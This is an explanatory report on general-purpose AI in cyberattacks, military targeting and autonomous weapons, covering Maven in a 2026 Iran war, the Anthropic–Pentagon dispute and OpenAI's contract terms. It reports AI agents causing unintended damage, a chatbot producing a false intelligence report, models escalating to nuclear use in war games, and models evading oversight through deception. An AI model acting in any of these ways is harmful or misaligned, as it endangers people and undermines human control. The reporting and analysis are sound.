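Neither attack caused any reported physical destruction, and both were tiny compared with NotPetya. In June 2017, this worm spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and made the data on their computers unrecoverable. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. A White House estimate reported by Wired put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The published accounts of GTG-1002 and the Hugging Face attack include no comparable figure, but even a $10 million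 cleanup at Hugging Face would have cost less than a thousandth of that estimate.

NotPetya also shows that physical destruction is too strict a test for a cyberweapon. It mostly destroyed data rather than machines, yet it left Maersk unable to run many of its ports normally. Even $10 billion in damage is far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so an AI system could do as much damage as NotPetya without meeting that definition.

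NotPetya got into its first victims through a supply-chain attack, the same general kind of attack that Astra carried out in AISI's simulation. It was so damaging also because its makers had designed it to spread by itself and make data unrecoverable, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's agents had such a plan. But an attack can do more damage than anyone intends. NotPetya also hit companies in Russia, which its makers presumably did not want. OpenAI's agents had already done unintended damage on a small scale on 4 July, when their heavy use of an internal software service knocked it offline.

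## General-purpose models in military targeting

Software can propose military targets faster than people can check them. A similar problem arose in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, where the operators spent minutes approving work that had taken Claude hours. The US military used Claude to help rank targets in its 2026 war with Iran, as part of a targeting system called Maven. The responsible commander says that people made the final decisions. If so, Maven was decision support rather than an autonomous weapon, but that distinction can depend on what one officer does in the last minute before a strike.

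### From data to a strike

Before an armed force strikes, it has to collect data such as satellite images and intercepted messages, interpret the data, choose a target, match it with a weapon and approve the attack. Officers call this sequence the kill chain.

General-purpose models are most useful in the stages of targeting that consist of reading and writing. A model can translate messages, compare a hundred reports about one building, rank a list of possible targets or draft the paperwork for a strike. Militaries usually use smaller vision models, trained for the purpose, to recognise a tank in a drone video, and missiles steer with even simpler software.

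Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets with no further action from an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The table applies these definitions to some made-up arrangements.

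| Arrangement | Classification |
|---|---|
| A model summarises reports, and an officer chooses the targets | Decision support |
| Software ranks 50 buildings, and an officer approves each strike | Decision support |
| Software chooses a building and strikes it unless an officer objects within 30 seconds | Autonomous weapon system |
| Software chooses a building and strikes it with nobody watching | Autonomous weapon system |

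The second and third arrangements differ in what happens if the officer does nothing, though the same officer might look at the same screen for 30 seconds in both.

The ICRC's definition also depends on whether a person still has to act after activation, so it draws almost the same line. But the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that no definition has international agreement. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so an AI agent that chose and attacked computer networks by itself would not count as an autonomous weapon under it.

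The latest published version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons took effect on 25 January 2023 and was the first major update since 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

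The 2023 version of the Pentagon directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgement is appropriate, and an officer who decides where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon may have exercised enough, even if nobody approves each strike. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In 2026, the US and Russian delegations had a requirement for human verification of AI-selected targets removed from a draft of UN rules, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*.

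Bondar and Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, think the Pentagon is wrong to look for autonomy in the individual drone. The software that directs many drones could choose the targets while each drone only flies to the coordinates it receives. They want the directive to treat such software as a weapon system in its own right. This follows from the existing definition, which depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. However, they would also cover any AI agent in the military whose actions "can lead to a kill", and that could include a chatbot that summarises intelligence but chooses no targets.

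### Maven in the war with Iran

Palantir, a data analytics company, built the Maven Smart System under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. It then classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares plans for strikes. In March 2026, the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which gives it a permanent place in the military's plans and budget.

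Press accounts name Claude as the general-purpose model in Maven at the start of the war, although Anthropic and the Pentagon were then in dispute over contract limits on its use. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the system used Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. The article also cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, during which US forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

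Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI helped his staff process large amounts of information quickly and that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. He did not say how long anyone spent on each target. A single team checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, while 20 teams working in parallel would have almost half an hour. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, which would have allowed more time for each. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets, how often they rejected a proposal, or how often they changed Claude's ranking, so outsiders can't tell whether human approval was a real check.

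### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 157 to at least 168, most of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that walls separated the two by 2017 and that the school had a football pitch by 2018. The school also had a website.

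The explanation for the strike comes mostly from anonymous officials who described to Bloomberg an internal investigation that the Pentagon has not released. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays their account that the main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. Some analysts had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The order for an overwhelming first assault then left less time to check targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians.

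The officials also said AI contributed to the failure. Some personnel relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company built tools that look for reasons to disqualify a target.

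It is not known whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude ranked it, or whether a person checked the site again before the launch. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon questions like these in March. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing published so far shows that software decided to hit the school without human involvement. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in this strike, but the finding did not address the role of AI.

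Former officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame, because people had supplied the outdated data. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the failure involved both: people failed to update the record, and others trusted software to catch the mistake although nobody had made sure that it could. In The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, Tyler Saltsman, whose company sells competing military models, blames the AI for having learned from old data. But the published accounts describe an old database entry, which would have misled even a recently trained model.

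### The Chinese vessel

The clearest reported case of a chatbot's own mistake affecting a military operation dates from spring 2026. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times.

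An analyst at the US special operations command for the Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to put the findings into the standard format, and sent the report to commanders. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered where its contents had come from, and stopped the operation.

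The standard format probably made things worse. The finished report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as equally reliable. A rough note that a chatbot had flagged possible nuclear equipment would have prompted questions.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have responded. A boarding might have led only to a diplomatic protest. CNN did not report what the ship was really carrying, and it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million people had used the Pentagon's own chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, in its first five months, but nothing published connects that platform to the case.

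The chatbot did not select a target or control a weapon, and Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project points out that nobody had designed it for targeting. The rules on autonomous weapons would therefore not have caught the error. A general-purpose model can affect the use of force from the first stage of the sequence, when an analyst uses it as an ordinary office tool.

### Fewer mistakes or faster ones

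People make serious targeting mistakes without AI. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after relying on faulty maps. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, argued in 2021 that AI could reduce civilian deaths by identifying targets better than people do. He cited an analysis of Afghan cases in which misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, so even perfect identification would not have prevented the other half.

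The Minab case gives this argument some support. A language model told to search for signs of civilian use might well have found the school's website. It could also run such a search on every target on a list of 1,000, which a human team might not have time to do. Palantir's new tools seem to have a similar purpose.

Current systems are not clearly better than people at identifying targets. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers recognised tanks about 84% of the time. These figures may be out of date, and the Maven figure is for vision software rather than a language model. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

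More accurate targeting can also lead to more deaths if it allows more strikes. Suppose that, without AI, an air force carries out 100 strikes a day and misidentifies the target in four of them. AI halves the error rate to two in 100 but lets the air force carry out 1,000 strikes a day, so it now hits 20 wrong targets a day instead of four. If the war requires 1,000 strikes in total, AI has still helped, because those strikes cause 20 errors instead of 40. If the extra speed leads commanders to attack targets they would otherwise have left alone, AI may have made things worse. Advocates tend to assume the first case and critics the second, and the public evidence from Iran isn't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

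Hurried reviewers are a problem in both cases, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion when they are short of time and the computer has usually been right. A more accurate system can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. One remedy is to insert known mistakes into the list and measure how many the reviewers find.

The Pentagon's monitoring appears to be patchy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the 10 had identified risks in using their systems in operations, which may be a good sign, since teams that found no risks may not have looked for them. More worryingly, three officials did not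 know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and the division responsible for teaching the responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 are too few to represent the rest.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested what language models do when they make the decisions in an international crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had copies of the same model play the leaders of eight invented nations for 14 turns. Each turn, a nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral one, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack. All five models escalated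 to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks.

The Debrief's *Global Conflict from AI* quotes GPT-4 as justifying a nuclear attack by saying that it just wanted peace in the world, but the quotation came from GPT-4-Base, a version not trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Nobody was offering that version as an adviser, so its strange reasoning is poor evidence about the products armed forces buy.

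In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, but full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave the opponent what it wanted, although the models sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply in those with a deadline.

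Payne designed the games as nuclear crises between hostile powers, and neither study compared the models with human players in the same games, so the 95% does not estimate how likely an AI adviser is to recommend nuclear war. A model may also treat a war game as a game, in which using every available weapon has no real consequences. The deadline result is more informative because it comes from comparing the same model under two conditions. Real crises usually have deadlines, and the result suggests that a small change in how an officer describes a situation could change a model's advice a lot.

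Neither study tested targeting. Ranking buildings by military importance is a narrower task than deciding whether to start a nuclear war, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. The simulations are more relevant to a staff officer who asks a chatbot how to respond to an enemy's move.

### Why a large model rarely steers a weapon

Tests with unarmed robots give some idea of how well general-purpose models act in the physical world. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), the company Andon Labs connected language models to a robot vacuum cleaner and gave them household errands such as delivering butter. The models chose only high-level actions, such as moving to a place or taking a picture, and other software drove the wheels. The best model scored 40%, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95%.

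Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested models as advisers instead. Two teams of four employees without robotics experience, one with Claude and one without, had to program a robot dog to fetch a ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. With only one team in each condition, the difference could easily reflect the people involved, but it fits the view that models help more with building a robot's software than with controlling the robot directly.

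These tests used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The robots also worked indoors, with no enemy hiding from them or jamming their signals and no civilians to tell apart from soldiers. The results, including the low score with a vacuum cleaner, therefore do not show how a model would perform in a weapon such as an armed drone.

Speed and reliability are two reasons to expect difficulties in using a general-purpose model to fly a drone. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres in the two seconds a model might take to answer, while the software that keeps the drone stable makes corrections hundreds of times a second. A model that makes one decision a second and is right 99% of the time will make about six wrong decisions in a ten-minute flight. At low altitude, a wrong turn has to be corrected immediately, unlike an error in a written summary, which an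 editor can fix later.

The computers on cheap drones are also too limited to run large models. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 100 gigabytes of memory, far more than a cheap drone carries. Producing each token also requires reading nearly all the parameters in an ordinary model, so a computer that reads 100 gigabytes a second would produce about one token a second. With a three-billion-parameter model, it could produce about 33, but the smaller model would contain less knowledge and be worse at reasoning. Some designs read only part of the model for each token, which increases speed but doesn't reduce the memory needed.

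A drone could instead query a large model in a data centre, but this requires a constant connection, which terrain, distance or jamming can cut. Operating without a connection is one of the main reasons for making a weapon autonomous. Bondar and Mande write that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are routine in Ukraine, but that a typical strike by one drone still takes three to six people. They also write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, although elsewhere in the paper they say Russia already fields fully autonomous systems.

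Most of these limits apply only to a model that flies the weapon. A model that chooses targets from a list can take minutes and run in a data centre far from the fighting. If an armed force let Maven or a similar system send its choices directly to drones or missiles without an officer's approval, a large model could select the targets in an autonomous weapon system while much simpler software flew the weapons.

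## The dispute over autonomous weapons between Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use the model in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and has so far won in one court and lost in another. Neither court based its ruling on whether a general-purpose model is reliable enough to choose targets.

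### From the 2025 contracts to the ultimatum

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the companies would develop AI agents for national security work.

US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of the relationship is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, and already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence before the dispute over autonomous weapons began. They always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

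In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

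Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

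The Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline, but Anthropic said the language made "virtually no progress" on the two exceptions, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused the demand.

### What Anthropic objected to

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He refused to supply Claude for them, arguing that current models are "simply not reliable enough" and that such weapons need guardrails that do not exist yet.

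He did not object to autonomous weapons as such, writing that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable. He objected to mass domestic surveillance itself, which he called "incompatible with democratic values", and a more capable model would make that problem worse.

Greater reliability might still not be enough for Anthropic, because Amodei also demands oversight. Suppose soldiers misidentify four targets in 100 and a model misidentifies only three. Even so, 500 drones running that model could all make the same mistake on the same day, with nobody nearby to notice that a strike looks wrong.

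Amodei's statement gives no error rates and does not specify how reliable a model would have to be, which weakens Anthropic's case. Anthropic also has no capability threshold for autonomous weapons, so there is no agreed test that a better model could pass. The Pentagon had some reason to worry that Anthropic alone would decide when its conditions were met. Anthropic's claim about reliability is still plausible. A few months later, US forces nearly boarded a ship because of a chatbot's mistake about its cargo, and reading a cargo list is easier than recognising a target that is trying to hide.

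### What the Pentagon objected to

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In his view, the law and elected leaders should set the limits on how the military fights. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that these decisions belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk without intending sabotage.

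Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have seen this as flexibility, but a commander under missile attack might not have time for the call.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon, through its spokesman Sean Parnell, also denied wanting autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's restriction on such weapons would have had little effect on the military at the time. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them, so "any lawful use" would have covered them, and the department can rewrite the directive itself. The two sides were arguing more about who could change the limit later than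 about what the military planned to do that year.

The argument about elected government is strong against a supplier that changes its terms in the middle of a war, but weaker against one that states them before the sale, because the buyer can then go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch. The argument would be stronger if every leading developer imposed the same limits, because a few companies that voters could not remove would then be deciding how a democracy may fight.

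### The designation

Trump's order of 27 February gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March, using two laws. Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He described Anthropic as hostile and warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to see why he would have wanted a contract with a company he thought was likely to sabotage the military's work.

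Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts. The table compares the results.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
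| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. Anthropic had also shown that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government backed away from its claim that it could. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic. She also stressed that the Pentagon is free to buy its AI from someone else.

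The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The court accepted that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, whatever the developer's intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent.

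The evidence about refusals looks weaker in Judge Lin's account. She describes a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The appeals court also gave weight to Anthropic's ability to train the model and, in theory, to send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Lin found that Anthropic can only replace one model with another, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Testing can't entirely rule out hidden behaviour in any developer's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is technically no riskier than the others.

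### The position in December 2026

Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the two rulings leave Anthropic free of the wider restrictions but let the Pentagon remove its products from military systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the company argued that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor.

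Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. In a filing quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they noted that the Pentagon had announced its decision four days before formally making it, and warned that developers could not keep their safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" leads to a designation. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance.

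Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three examples are a weak basis for a forecast, since federal appeals courts turn down most requests for a full-court hearing. As of early December, the court does not appear to have decided whether to take the case.

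Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also quotes his complaint that the company's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions would be much broader than the two exceptions in the court record, and they are hard to reconcile with the military's use of Claude in the Maven targeting system at the start of the Iran war.

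### OpenAI's rules on weapons

OpenAI has loosened its limits on military use. Its usage rules banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024, when it rewrote them and removed the ban on military and warfare uses. The new rules still banned using its services to harm people, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The Intercept, a news site, reported the change two days later. OpenAI said that some national security uses fit its mission, and mentioned cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones.

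Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February 2026, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI told the government it opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the government to offer other companies the same terms.

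The contract clause that OpenAI published is weaker than its summary. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the phrase Anthropic rejected. The ban on using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive does not require human control of every strike, so if no other rule requires it for a particular weapon, the clause does not stop an OpenAI model from directing that weapon.

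The word "direct" is also unclear. It could mean steering a weapon, giving it a target or commanding a group of weapons. A model might choose 50 buildings and pass the list to other software that launches the missiles. The model would then have made the most important decision without steering anything. "Independently" is unclear too, because the model's role might not count as independent if an officer watches the screen and could press a stop button.

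OpenAI says that its contract refers to the laws and policies of early 2026, so later changes can't loosen the limits. In the published excerpt, however, only the sentence about testing cites a dated version of the directive. The sentence about human control refers to law and policy without a date. Other parts of the contract may settle whether later changes apply.

OpenAI's other assurance is technical. It provides its models only through the cloud and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself. Cloud-only access makes it harder to use an OpenAI model in a drone that has lost its connection, but it does not stop a model in a data centre from selecting targets.

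### The principles of July 2026

On 8 July, OpenAI published principles for its work with governments. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) repeats that its contract allows no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the ban was still in place in late November.

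OpenAI's principles do not exclude offensive military operations or work on targeting. OpenAI will not support systems that select and engage targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but this "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People have to make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. Systems that automate much of the targeting process get closer scrutiny.

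Suppose an officer sends out drones for six hours over a ten-kilometre square, with orders to destroy armoured vehicles, and a model chooses which vehicles to hit. This is an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition. OpenAI's principles could allow it, although the company's one-line summary of them suggests otherwise. The table applies each company's published wording to this case and three others.

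| Made-up arrangement | Anthropic's exception | OpenAI's contract clause | OpenAI's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model summarises intelligence for an officer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A model ranks targets and an officer approves each strike | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed after closer scrutiny |
| An officer sets the area, time and target type, and a model chooses each target | Probably barred | Barred only if law or policy requires human control | Possibly allowed |
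| A model chooses and attacks targets without limits set by people | Barred | Barred only if law or policy requires human control | Barred |

Anthropic's wording only "probably" bars the third arrangement, because an officer who sets the limits may not be "entirely" out of the loop. The companies agree about the two arrangements in which an officer makes the decision, and these probably cover most current military uses of language models.

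OpenAI deserves credit for warning in its principles that reviewers may defer to the software or lack the time to assess its output, which would make their approval empty. But it sets no numerical standard for "appropriate", such as a minimum time per target, so two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same system. OpenAI expects its decisions on individual projects to set precedents for later ones. It promises to share those precedents within the company, which will not help outsiders understand them.

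### What the contract records show

The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's contracts with the four companies and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in 2025 to build prototypes for purposes including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies technology in war, told Biddle that the records show engineers working closely with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

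One version of OpenAI's contract calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI denies agreeing to this, saying that the document was an early draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase at OpenAI's request. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing marked the document as a draft. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew this a few hours later. The records are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the clause, but they do not settle whether OpenAI accepted it.

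A military customer can have innocent reasons to want fewer refusals. An analyst who asks about an enemy's chemical weapons needs an answer, but an ordinary model may mistake the question for a request for help making them. Refusing to tell a novice how to make a pathogen is a safeguard working as intended, but a military customer can see the same behaviour as a defect, and the appeals court counted a refusal as evidence of a security risk.

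### Limits on a lawful customer

Anthropic and OpenAI limit the use of their models in autonomous weapons mainly through contracts and usage rules, not through capability tests like those for biology and cyberattacks. The expected user is an armed force that identifies itself, has legal authority to use weapons and may know more about them than the AI developer does, so testing whether a model helps a novice would be of little use.

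Contractual limits depend on the developer's bargaining power. A model's refusal to explain how to grow a pathogen protects the public from anyone who uses the model, while a contract binds only the customer who signed it, and that customer can switch to another supplier. By 1 May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude from being used in a way the company considered unsafe, but it could not prevent the use of other general-purpose models in autonomous weapons.

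### Who can check the limits

Anthropic had almost no way to check whether the military was following the company's rules. It could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude. The government version had a monitoring tool that gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. The company would have had to learn of a violation from the Pentagon, a contractor or the press.

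In his memo, Michael held it against Anthropic that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He later explained that an unnamed executive had made a comment to a software supplier. Neither side disputes that Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use of Claude.

OpenAI has more access on paper. It runs its own safeguards in the cloud, including classifiers, and has engineers with security clearances working with the government. It claims this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits. A classifier could catch an open request to run an attack without human approval. It would have more trouble with a request to rank 40 vehicles by threat, because the text could be the same whether an officer reads the answer or a launch system acts on it. OpenAI's staff would need to see the rest of the weapon system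 to tell these cases apart, and the published terms do not guarantee that access.

If OpenAI found a violation, it could end the contract. That would be a severe step during a war, and the Pentagon might treat it as confirmation that suppliers are a risk.

People inside the government are best placed to check. The Pentagon's testers can examine the whole system before anyone uses it, and its inspector general and cleared members of Congress can ask for records afterwards. They would need logs that show what the model proposed, who approved it, how long the approval took and how often people rejected a proposal. OpenAI's principles call for oversight by officials with the necessary authority, expertise and access, and for audit logs for riskier uses. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon keeps such logs for its targeting systems.

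## How laws and treaties define these capabilities

A company can change its own thresholds, and a contract binds only those who sign it. Laws and treaties apply more broadly, but they need definitions that a regulator or court can use. Since 2023, several governments have tried to define dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models. Their definitions mostly cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and none of the main ones mentions autonomous weapons.

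### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In the official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a "dual-use foundation model" is a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

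- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception

These were only examples, so officials could perhaps have added a model that was good at guiding weapons.

The order's definition depended on what a model could do. A model could meet it without having harmed anyone, and the order set no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses.

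Companies developing such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their red teaming. Until the department set its own criteria, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. Its planned guidelines for red teaming excluded AI used as a component of a national security system, a legal category that includes computers built into weapons.

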